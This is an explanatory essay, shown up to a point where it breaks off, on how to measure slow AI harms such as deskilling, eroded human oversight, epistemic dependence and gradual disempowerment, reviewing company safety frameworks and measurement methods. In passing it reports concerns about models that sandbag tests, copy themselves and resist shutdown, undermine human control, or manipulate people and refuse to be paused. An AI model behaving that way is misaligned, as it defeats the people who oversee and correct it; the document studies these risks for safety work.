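# Measuring slow, cumulative harms from AI

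## What slow, cumulative AI harms are

A cumulative harm from AI builds up from many small effects, over time or across many people, with no single event that marks it. Someone who lets software do a task for years may lose the skill. A population that gets most of its answers from a few chatbots may form fewer opinions independently. The second harm is also diffuse, meaning that it is spread thinly over many people. Developers of advanced AI already run safety tests, but mostly for harms a model could help someone cause on purpose, and methods for detecting slow harms are much newer.

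A software team might start using an AI coding agent, a program that writes changes to the team's code and submits them for approval. Human reviewers read each change before it goes live, but each month they approve a few more and write fewer comments. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rise in approvals among 400 reviewers, whose approval rate for AI-written code went from 30.1% in their earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. The code may have improved, in which case approving more of it is sensible. But if the reviewers' attention fell faster than the error rate, they now miss faulty code that they would have caught a year ago, and the change was too gradual for anyone to say when it began.

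By contrast, an attacker who uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network and shut it down causes a harm with a date and a victim. A developer can test for this danger in advance by giving the model a practice network and seeing whether it gets in. A structured test of an AI system is called an evaluation, and one that checks whether a model can do a specific dangerous thing is a dangerous-capability evaluation. Companies often tie the results to a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. This approach makes sense when the danger lies mostly in what the model can do. The coding agent could pass every such test, because the change on that team was in the reviewers.

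The team may be losing human oversight, meaning people's practical ability to notice, question, correct or stop what an AI system does. A human still approves every change, so an auditor who checked only for approval would not detect any loss. Oversight erosion is a decline in this ability over time, even where the formal review step remains.

A related worry is epistemic dependence, which means relying on AI for beliefs or judgements to the point where one no longer checks them, or could not form them without it. Deference alone isn't dependence, and it is often reasonable; most people defer to their doctor. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, focuses on whether deferring leaves a person with a distorted picture of reality, or with value judgements that aren't really their own. It doesn't treat deference as a problem in itself or a sign of one. How often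 people take an AI's advice is therefore weak evidence of harm.

### Four properties that come apart

Writers on these harms tend to conflate four properties: slow onset, a small effect per use, many people affected, and being hard to reverse. Each creates a different measurement problem.

A harm with slow onset takes a long time to become noticeable, so measuring it requires records from before it started and observation for longer than most product cycles. If the effect per use is small, inspecting single conversations or approvals reveals very little. Spread matters because a change too slight to detect in any one person can still be large in total. Difficulty of reversal depends on whether people regain what they had if, once somebody notices the harm, they stop using the AI or are retrained.

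Some invented but ordinary cases show how the properties separate.

| Case | Slow onset | Small effect per use | Many people | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers on one team check AI-written code a little less each month | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not; a manager can restore the checks |
| An update makes a chatbot slightly more flattering to every user overnight, and the developer withdraws it a week later | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly not |
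| An attacker uses AI to steal and publish millions of medical records | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A laboratory dismisses the last staff who can run it without its AI system | No | No | No | Yes |
| A whole profession's trainees never learn a task because AI does it for them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, once those who could teach it retire |

The harm from the flattering chatbot is spread across many people, but a decent test before release might catch it, because the change is in the model and arrives all at once. The trainees are a harder case because no test of the model would reveal the problem, and by the time employers notice it, the experienced workers who could have taught them may have retired.

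A harm that builds slowly is not necessarily hard to reverse. A bad habit that took years to form may be broken with a month of practice, while a single political decision can bind people for a very long time. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses the term lock-in for the processes that make an established choice hard to undo. He traces them more to sunk costs, organisational routines and the need to coordinate with others than to technical merit. One of his examples is railway gauge, the distance between the rails. An act of Parliament settled Britain's "gauge war" in 1846, and one standard replaced more than twenty incompatible gauges in the United States after the American Civil War.

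### Decisive and accumulative risk

The most serious form of the worry is existential risk, the possibility of human extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's prospects. Writers on existential risk from AI have mostly pictured a sudden event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis, in which an AI system far more capable than people causes an abrupt, vast catastrophe. The usual example is a machine told to make paperclips, which seizes the world's resources to make more of them and removes the humans who might switch it off.

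Kasirzadeh also describes an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions pile up and interact, and society gradually loses its capacity to absorb shocks. Eventually, a trigger that society could have survived earlier causes it to collapse. Kasirzadeh distinguishes the decisive and accumulative pathways by where the trouble starts, how it spreads and how it develops. The decisive pathway starts with a single superintelligent system that can reach every important part of society. Its growing power helps it gain still more, and nothing holds it back. The accumulative pathway starts with many different AI systems that each disturb some part of society, such as labour markets or the news. These disturbances spread along particular connections and make one another worse.

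Her worked example is set in 2040. By then, years of AI-made disinformation have worn away trust, automation has destabilised the economy, and household devices have become easy entry points for hackers. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer believe official information resist attempts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars. In her account, society can't recover from the blackout because of the earlier losses.

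The distinction between slow and sudden harms is therefore less sharp than it sounds. Kasirzadeh likens the accumulative pathway to both climate change and the build-up of nuclear weapons. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who contrasts the two. In his account, climate change adds up small effects from everyone's choices, while nuclear weapons let a few powerful actors cause a sudden catastrophe. The two descriptions of nuclear weapons are compatible, because a stockpile grows gradually but a nuclear war would be quick.

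She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that today's world is far more tightly connected, and points to how fast COVID-19 turned from a regional health crisis into a global one. This explains why a collapse would spread, but it gives less support to the claim that nobody could rebuild afterwards, which is what would make the risk existential.

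Another objection is that so many interacting effects are impossible to track. Kasirzadeh sees this complexity as a reason for better monitoring. She proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She does not say where the critical thresholds lie or what an early warning would look like. Without progress on these measurement problems, the monitoring bodies would not know what to watch.

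### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kasirzadeh's pathway still ends with a trigger, but Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a pathway in 2025 that doesn't need one. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that as AI improves incrementally and replaces human participation, people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any system seizing power. This hypothesis is called gradual disempowerment.

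The argument begins with why economies and governments serve people tolerably well, despite wars and pollution. One reason is that people control them explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy. The other is that these institutions have needed people. Firms need workers and armies need soldiers, so a state that treats its population badly enough weakens itself. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, said in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He explains the rise of liberal democracy in the same way. In his account, countries whose people were educated and could vote fought better and produced more, so their rivals had to keep up.

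AI then removes that need, even if nobody intends it. In *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the process starts when AI works well. A financial firm's AI trading systems beat human traders, or a politician with AI advisers wins elections, and competitors copy them. The first adopters gain power. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI's strategy and the share price plummets, or officials find that they don't understand the system running a public service well enough to change it. This is oversight erosion on the scale of a company or a ministry. Meanwhile, the systems keep optimising for measures of success, such as viewing time, that only roughly match what is good for people.

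In the last step, losses in one domain weaken resistance in the others. People who have lost their place in the economy have less political bargaining power, and the firms that replaced them have more. Media companies that use AI to make increasingly compelling content can shift what voters want. Duvenaud thinks that if 30% or 40% of a population had no work and plenty of time to protest, a government would feel forced to restrict protest. It would also have one less reason to let people move about freely, because they would no longer need to get to work. Eventually, institutions may stop attending to people's needs, and people may have no way to correct them.

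*Who's in Charge?* connects this long-run story to how people use AI now. Before people compete with AI systems acting alone, they will probably compete with other people working alongside AI. If these teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well than the work of people without AI, then economically important work drifts away from those values while humans are still nominally doing it.

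### The main objection, and the reply

In online discussion of the paper, several critics said that the scenario is implausible if each AI system reliably does what its user intends, and if making it do so costs little extra. Shareholders, board members and ministers want to keep their power, they argued. With capable and faithful AI advisers, they could ask where a proposed arrangement was heading, learn that it would sideline them, and choose another. They would need only self-interest to do this, not public spirit or large-scale coordination. The critics do worry that a few people might use AI to grab power from everyone else, but they regard that as a different problem with different remedies.

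One argument is that most AI systems will serve the companies and states that deploy them, rather than individuals. These institutions are less devoted to human interests than they look, and even their leaders often follow the organisation's logic more than they direct it. Competition adds to the problem because, if AI systems can work through the equivalent of a meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits days for its humans to reach a considered view may lose to one that doesn't.

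They also doubt that loyal advisers can solve problems that nobody can solve alone. One of them gave the example of several small states in an arms race, each with its own brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might find cleverer ways to commit their side in advance, and the weaker states might refuse any deal for fear of losing out later. The same author was unsure of the answer and said that the disagreement depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

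Much also depends on whether keeping humans in charge causes a single loss or repeated ones. The critics expect a single loss, in which people who use their AI badly fall behind and the others keep their share. Defenders of the paper expect a loss in every round of competition, so that anyone who keeps humans in charge is eventually driven out. As a historical comparison, Duvenaud points to the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections when industry arrived but still mostly missed out on the new wealth. He admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans could not keep collecting a small income from a machine economy indefinitely.

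The two sides disagree about whether the influence most people could lose would end up with a few other humans or with nobody, and no one has evidence that settles this. For measurement, though, their views overlap a good deal, since most people could lose influence on either account.

Jedlička instead criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for modeling only the feedback that makes things worse and treating society as passive, when people do resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and in 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded rules to protect its members from AI. This is a fair complaint about scenarios in which things steadily get worse, although Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. It is also a reason to track people's capacity to resist in its own right. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts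 disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it, so heavy dependence on AI is not enough.

### Harms that need no catastrophe

The milder harms don't depend on any of this. A pathologist who can no longer read a slide unaided endangers patients when the software fails, even if liberal democracy is doing well. The claim that AI use erodes a skill is also much easier to check than a claim about the fate of institutions. Researchers have to show that people used the AI, that their unaided ability fell, and that the use caused the decline. They can study all of that now, with existing tools and people doing their ordinary jobs. Someone who finds gradual disempowerment far-fetched may still want to know whether the reviewers on that software team would notice a serious bug.

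## What current safety frameworks test for and what they leave out

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds one. All three set thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI and Google also have thresholds for cyberattacks, and Google and Anthropic have them for AI systems that might undermine human control. None of them has a threshold for lost skills, oversight erosion or epistemic dependence. The omission is partly deliberate, and OpenAI's published criteria explain much of it.

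### How a threshold test works

A threshold test starts with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to a particular disaster. In one threat model from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a lone attacker uses AI to break into military or industrial computer systems. OpenAI works out what an AI model would need to be able to do for this to happen and sets that as the capability threshold. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

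OpenAI wants to know the most that a skilled attacker could get out of a model, so it tests a version that rarely refuses and gives it good tools. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark that involves turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so staff built a second test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra clearly beat the previous model on it. Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system, where it found new flaws in both and chained them into working attacks.

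Because of these results, OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On September 1 it concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. By then it had delayed parts of the model's development and release. It had also trained Astra to resist attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, and in testing Astra refused 91.5% of these attempts, compared with 59% for its predecessor. At first, only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features.

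The procedure works well for this danger. OpenAI could run the tests on the model itself, and the results changed what the company did before the public had access. But the procedure would not suit a slow harm, because it measures the most a model can do when experts use it. Whether code reviewers stay alert, for example, depends on what the model usually does and how people respond to it over months.

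### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI sets thresholds for a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Slow harms can meet more of these criteria than one might expect.

A risk is plausible only if it has an identifiable causal path from advanced AI to severe harm. Kasirzadeh's scenario and that of Kulveit and colleagues each include such a path, and less dramatic ones would also count. For instance, pathologists who can no longer read slides unaided might miss a software fault that produces wrong diagnoses across a whole health system.

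Slow, cumulative harms could also meet OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which is death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The definition doesn't require the damage to come from one event or within a set period. The United States produces roughly $30 trillion of goods and services a year. If careless checking of AI work cost the country 0.5% of that, the loss would be $150 billion a year, or $300 billion after two years.

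It is harder to judge whether a slow harm is net new, meaning that nobody could have brought it about with the tools of 2021, at least at the same scale or cost. The answer depends a good deal on how broadly one describes the outcome. Deskilling in general isn't new, since airlines worried about pilots losing manual skills to autopilots long before 2021. But it probably would be new if a whole profession's trainees never learned to form a judgement because software did it for them.

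A risk meets the fifth criterion if people feel the harm immediately once the outcome occurs, or if no feasible remedy exists. A slow harm can therefore qualify if it has no feasible remedy. The harm from lax code reviewers probably meets neither condition, because it is gradual and reversible. The harm from the untrained profession could meet the second once the profession's last teachers have retired.

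Even an irreversible slow harm would still fail OpenAI's measurability criterion, which requires capability evaluations that closely track the potential for severe harm. These evaluations test the model, but the relevant changes are in people, so a researcher could measure the trainees' decline perfectly and still not meet the criterion as worded. The model's capability is also a poor proxy for the harm, because a more capable model may tempt people to check its work less but also leaves fewer mistakes for them to catch.

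OpenAI has been more flexible about AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research), which it tracks even though it describes the harmful consequences as hard to predict. A model reaches the lower threshold if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. This threshold compares people's work with a fixed baseline, and a threshold for how many errors human reviewers catch could do much the same.

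The company also keeps a second list, of dangers that need more research before they can qualify for the first. It includes models that deliberately underperform in tests and models that copy themselves and resist shutdown but, like the first list, no slow harms.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Of the risks these frameworks have covered, persuasion is the closest to epistemic dependence. OpenAI stopped tracking it in April 2025. The company said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It explained that persuasion did not fit the new criteria and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. That may well be true, but society would need measurements to act on, and developers hold much of the relevant data.

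OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements in California and the EU, covers "harmful manipulation" alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It has defined tiers of rising danger for the other three risks but not for manipulation, where it expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing beforehand.

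The definition is also narrow. It covers the strategic distortion of human behaviour and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. It probably wouldn't cover millions of people gradually ceasing to form their own opinions because a chatbot was convenient, since nobody would be trying to steer them.

The new framework's examples of severe harm fit slow harms less well than the older definition does. The examples are more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". One software failure that killed 60 patients would match, but 6,000 extra deaths spread over many hospitals and several years would not, even if they all had the same cause. OpenAI's examples are part of a broader definition of severe harm, so they don't formally exclude the second case, but they do give staff an idea of what to look for.

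Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it if, over the course of its interactions with people, it can systematically and substantially change their beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough to cause harm on a severe scale. Google calls this threshold exploratory. Google DeepMind (2026), the company's AI laboratory, studies the ability in experiments with human participants.

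Google recommends a moderate level of security against theft for such a model, partly because harm from manipulation would develop more slowly than harm from some other dangers, and partly because society can defend itself. Treating slowness as a reason for lighter protection makes sense for a visible propaganda campaign, which journalists and election officials can respond to. It's less convincing for a harm that people don't notice, because they can't use the extra time to defend themselves.

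### How the three companies compare

The companies revise these policies often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI (2026) says its older framework remains the foundation of its approach. In August 2026 the company promised to revise that framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but the changes it described concern monitoring, security and training models to behave well.

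| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 | 3.4, July 2026 |
| Dangers with thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research and models that might undermine human control | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
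| Scale of harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Severe harm, plus "significant" harm for some dangers | The most severe harms, such as existential threats or destabilised global systems |
| When it reassesses | A new model or major change could plausibly reach a threshold | A later version is more capable in a way that could undermine the case for its safety | Every three to six months, and when a significantly more capable model appears |

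Anthropic's definition of catastrophe does not specify a death toll or require a single incident, so gradual disempowerment could fall under it. But the company addresses non-catastrophic concerns through its rules for users and its research on societal impacts. One of its thresholds covers AI systems that people "highly" rely on, that have wide access to sensitive assets and that could carry out sabotage. Anthropic therefore has a reason to track how much people depend on its models, although its concern is what the AI might do rather than the skills people might lose.

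Anthropic has also changed what happens at a threshold. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. The current policy relies more on written arguments, including a Risk Report on all its publicly released models every three to six months. This is a weaker promise about dangerous capabilities, but a regular report suits slow harms better than a one-off test because it could repeat the same measurement in each edition.

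These frameworks could also address oversight erosion through their safeguards, without adding a new category of harm. OpenAI counts effective human and AI oversight among the safeguards that could stop a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic lists code review for the same purpose. If the people doing this work have stopped paying attention, the safeguard is weaker than the company believes. OpenAI's procedure requires staff to choose a measure of how well each safeguard works and set a minimum level. On a plain reading, that would justify regular checks on whether its reviewers still catch errors. The checks would cover only the reviewers the company relies on for safety, not its customers' staff.

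### The EU's Code of Practice

European law leaves more room to consider slow harms. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can use to show they meet these duties, including the duty to keep monitoring a model after release. Appendix 1 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out the risks developers should consider.

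The framework begins with broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include risks to public mental health and democratic processes, and risks from concentration of power. A slow decline in people's ability to form independent political judgements would fall well within these categories.

However, the appendix lists only four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Each developer identifies other possible risks and judges for itself whether they are systemic. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists exactly these four. A developer can therefore take part in the Code without measuring epistemic dependence, unless its own analysis identifies that as a systemic risk.

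A harm doesn't have to be fast to count as a systemic risk, because the framework treats high velocity as a contributing characteristic rather than an essential one. Other contributing characteristics include growing with a model's reach, setting off further harms, and being difficult to reverse, and a slow harm could have all three.

The essential characteristics of a systemic risk are a bigger obstacle. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. A developer could argue that people also stop checking the work of older and weaker models, so the risk isn't specific to advanced ones. The counter-argument is that people have better reason to stop checking a system that is nearly always right, and that only a highly capable model can take over whole tasks. If that's correct,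 reliance should rise with capability, which researchers can test.

### Twelve releases that each pass

A developer that measures a slow harm could still miss it by comparing each release only with the one before. Suppose each new version of a coding agent lowers reviewers' ability to catch errors by 2% of its current level, and the developer investigates only when a single release lowers it by at least 5%. No release would trigger an investigation, but after twelve releases the reviewers would have lost about 21.5% of their original ability (1 − 0.98¹²).

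A fixed baseline solves this part of the problem. If the developer compares each release with the level before the first release, it sees a total loss of 4.0% after two releases and 5.9% after three, so the third release triggers an investigation.

Comparing each release with the original, rather than with the previous release, makes a cumulative loss much easier to detect. Suppose reviewers originally caught 70% of errors. After one release they catch 68.6%, and the developer would need roughly 17,000 test errors per version to detect so small a drop reliably. After twelve releases they catch about 55%, and about 160 test errors per version would be enough. (Both sample sizes assume independent results, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of spotting a real drop.) A developer that compares each release only with the previous one, using a few hundred test errors, will probably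 find no significant change each time.

The figures are invented, and real releases would not be so regular. Some might make reviewers better by explaining changes more clearly, and some of the loss would come from the passage of time rather than from any release. The example shows only that a large decline can occur even when every release passes.

For dangerous capabilities, the frameworks mostly account for small gains that add up over time. Their thresholds stay fixed as models improve, and OpenAI measures how much a model helps with weapons compared with the tools available in 2021. Google compares a later version with the last one that went through a full assessment, so it counts the small gains made since then. But the trigger for a new assessment is nearly always a gain in capability. An update that made a coding agent's summaries more reassuring, or let users approve ten changes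 with one click, could make reviewers less careful without making the model more capable. OpenAI does reassess after significant new features, but only if they cast doubt on its existing reports about the dangers it tracks.

### The case for a narrow focus

There are good reasons to keep slow harms out of these frameworks, the clearest being that a threshold works best when a harm has one main cause. If Astra can break into a well-defended system, OpenAI knows which model is responsible and can restrict it. But when code reviewers across an industry are catching fewer errors, the cause might be OpenAI's model, a competitor's, heavier workloads or a shortage of senior staff. A company that had to stop releases on such evidence would often hold back a model that wasn't responsible, and it could always blame another cause.

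This is a strong argument against making release depend on slow harms, but a weaker one against measuring them. Developers can vary some of the possible causes. For example, they could give different groups of users different versions of an approval screen and compare how many errors each group catches. The result would show whether one design leads users to miss more errors, though it would not explain the industry's decline.

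Timing is another difficulty, because developers can run a cyber test before release, but a loss of skill may take years of use to appear. No company is going to hold a model back that long, and the model would be obsolete by the time the results came in. Developers would have to rely on measurements after release, as OpenAI already proposes to do for manipulation. This is reasonable if the company decides beforehand what it will measure and what results would concern it. Otherwise, monitoring after release can become a way to put off deciding whether there is a problem.

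Some of the responsibility for measuring these harms falls on the developer, even if the remedy belongs to someone else, because the developer is often the only party with the necessary records. A hospital can't see how a model's behaviour changed between versions, or whether doctors elsewhere have started accepting more of its answers. There are still reasons to doubt that this is a developer's job. Hospitals decide how many pathologists to train and whether they practise without software, and medical regulators decide what pathologists must be able to do. Few people would want an AI company to monitor their beliefs for signs of dependence, however good its intentions.

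The remaining argument for leaving out slow harms is urgency. OpenAI says that it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. Events in August 2026 support this, when a model arrived that could attack well-defended systems and the company had to respond within days. Studying reviewers' attention spans that month would have been the wrong priority for safety staff. Still, collecting a baseline takes little work compared with the work on Astra, and nobody can do it afterwards. If developers leave slow harms until the urgent dangers are under control, many of the people they would want to test will have been using AI for years, and there may be no record of what they could do before.

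## Turning a vague harm into something measurable

Anyone who wants a baseline first has to decide what to count. Suppose an auditor records how often a team's code reviewers approve AI-written changes, to find out whether the reviewers are losing oversight. The approval rate is an indicator, something observable that stands for a harm nobody can observe directly. It's a poor indicator, since better code would raise it too. Construct validity is how well an indicator measures what it is supposed to measure, and many of the easiest numbers to collect about AI use have little of it.

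### From a concept to a number

Social scientists have spent decades working out how to measure vague concepts such as ideology and democracy. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, recommend that AI researchers borrow their method. It separates the various meanings people attach to a word, an explicit definition that ties the word to observable events, the instrument that records those events, and the resulting numbers. They think AI researchers often skip the definition, so nobody can tell exactly what the instrument measures. Writing down the definition also lets more people contribute. For example, pathologists with no opinion on how to score a test can still say what counts as proper supervision of diagnostic software.

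Wallach and colleagues also list ways to check an instrument. For example, a score for how many errors code reviewers catch should look reasonable to the reviewers, cover the kinds of error that matter, and roughly agree with other good measures, such as a senior engineer's second review of the same changes. It shouldn't simply track something else, like typing speed. It should fall, as expected, when reviewers are exhausted, and it should help predict which teams later ship serious bugs. The last check looks at the effects of measuring. If managers pay bonuses for the score, reviewers may learn to hunt for test errors and neglect the rest.

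Few existing measures would work for slow, cumulative harms. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 791 measures of whether AI systems follow ethical principles, drawn from 257 papers gathered up to February 2024. More than half assessed the model itself, and only a quarter looked at how people interact with its output. About 27% had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. The 205 measures that concerned harm to society dealt with how well people can understand AI systems and how much energy the systems use. None covered cultural, economic or political harm.

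Rismani and colleagues distinguish a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm, from the harm that people experience. How often users accept AI suggestions is at most a sign of a hazard. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one part of an AI system to a harm that users experienced.

### The parts of oversight

Asking what a person needs to prevent a harm helps define human oversight more precisely. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four conditions: power to affect the outcome, knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions (including the ability to stay attentive) and the intention to do the job properly. These conditions translate fairly well into four measurable components.

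| Component of oversight | Possible indicator | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Whether reviewers can see, and do open, the records they need to judge an output | People can open a file without understanding it |
| Ability to detect errors | Share of known errors caught in a seeded-error test, which places harmless errors in reviewers' work | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
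| Willingness to object | Share of the problems reviewers notice that they report | Reviewers may not admit to problems they let through |
| Power to stop | Share of justified objections that change the outcome, and how quickly | Managers may respond better in a drill |

A loss in any of these can make the others useless. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as pressing a broken stop button or objecting in a workplace that ignores objections by default. They also suggest that people who must file a report each time they overrule an AI system may choose not to overrule it if they think they couldn't explain the decision well.

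The components should be multiplied, because reviewers stop an error only if they succeed at every stage. Suppose they have the information they need for 90% of serious errors, detect 80% of those, object to 75% of the ones they detect, and get their way half the time they object. They then stop only 27% of serious errors (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5). Averaging the four figures would give about 74%, far more than the share they actually stop.

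European law requires much the same abilities. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's July 2026 text, the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system's design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system automatically. But the article sets no threshold for meeting any of these requirements.

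*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes how an auditor could use either a checklist or an experiment. The checklist would cover items such as whether a stop button exists and whether staff have had training, while the experiment would record whether people supervising the system catch its mistakes. Checklists are cheap but could pass an oversight process that doesn't work. Experiments are expensive, and their results may not carry over from one workplace to another. Checklists are also weak at detecting the erosion of oversight, because the stop button will still be there in five years whether or not anyone would notice a reason to press it.

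### The parts of epistemic dependence

A definition of dependence should leave room for sensible deference. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) is a useful starting point. It argues that people should treat an AI's answer as one reason for a belief, to be weighed with their other reasons, not substituted for them. Someone who believes a chatbot's answer about a drug interaction, but changes their mind when the leaflet contradicts it, is deferring without being dependent.

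Researchers can measure people's reliance on AI in four ways. They can count how often people adopt the AI's answer when it conflicts with their own, and how often people check its answers by opening a source or redoing a calculation. They can use cases with known answers to measure how accurate people are when the AI is wrong. They can also run a withdrawal test, which measures how well people do the task after losing access to the AI.

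Frequently deferring to an AI is no cause for concern if people also check its answers frequently. Deferring without checking may be fine for trivial questions, but it becomes worrying if people also accept the AI's mistakes on questions that matter, or can no longer answer questions they once could. Showing that people have lost an ability requires a record of what they could do before. A person who never understood tax law hasn't lost that understanding by asking a chatbot about it, though they may still be unable to notice bad advice.

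Questionnaires on AI dependence don't always measure whether people check what the AI writes. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such scales, reports that one of them, the Generative AI Dependency Scale, covers preoccupation with AI. Someone can believe everything a chatbot writes while rarely thinking about the chatbot, and a preoccupied user may still check every answer.

### Why adoption figures are not enough

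Companies already know how many people use their models and for what. An online forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, argues that rising use isn't necessarily a sign of disempowerment, because such figures don't separate empowering uses from disempowering ones. If everybody used AI to write all their code, they might have lost control of their software, or they might be building things they could never have built before. One commenter gives the example of musical instruments, which let people compose music they could never have produced with their voices alone. Counting pianos would show that people depend heavily on technology, but not whether it empowers them.

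The post suggests adding interviews and other social research to the adoption figures, along with some alternatives.

AI theorists have tried to define power mathematically. One well-known measure, POWER, averages how well an agent could achieve many possible goals from its current state. Oberman (2026) objects in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* that the result depends on how one weights the goals, whereas a real person has particular goals.

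His alternative starts with the share of a person's behaviour that follows an AI's advice, written ε. It changes with use:

ε(next) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly each message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. If η is 0.05 and δ is 0.02, someone who starts at zero follows the AI's advice about 37% of the time after ten rounds and eventually settles near 71%. Oberman defines disempowerment as the value the person could have secured without the AI, judged by their original goals, minus the value they can now expect. In one of his worked examples, an AI rewarded for approval never gains by building reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen, so a short test could miss the problem.

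The model is good for reasoning about what could go wrong, but it would be hard to apply to real people because researchers would need to know what a person values and what they could have achieved alone. Oberman acknowledges that the model keeps comparing people with their original unassisted selves even though unused skills fade, and that a single number for compliance is crude. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans, which is much of what empowering use looks like. For example, a driver might guess from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and choose another road.

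Measures that count available options can also overstate people's power when they don't know how to use those options. The forum post imagines an AI handing someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. The person could do anything in principle but has little power in practice. A power measure can also be a bad goal for an AI system. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) warns that a system designed to increase human power might manipulate people's beliefs or refuse to let them pause it.

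People who can't anticipate what an AI system will do have less control over it. The post contrasts an artist who realises a particular vision with someone who prompts an image generator and picks from the results. Researchers could test this by asking users to predict a system's output before they see it. But accurate predictions wouldn't prove that users have control, since a prisoner can predict the guards' routine perfectly and have no control over it. Unpredictability also isn't always a loss, since a good research assistant is useful partly because they find things their employer didn't expect.

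Self-report is an easy way to measure whether people feel in control, and nobody else can report how they feel. But it's a weak guide to what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed an AI's advice. Self-report is even less reliable when change is gradual, because people who have slowly stopped checking may not remember how much they used to check.

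### Weight on advice

Reliance researchers take a more direct approach. They ask for an answer, show the AI's advice and let the person revise. For numerical answers, they then calculate the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

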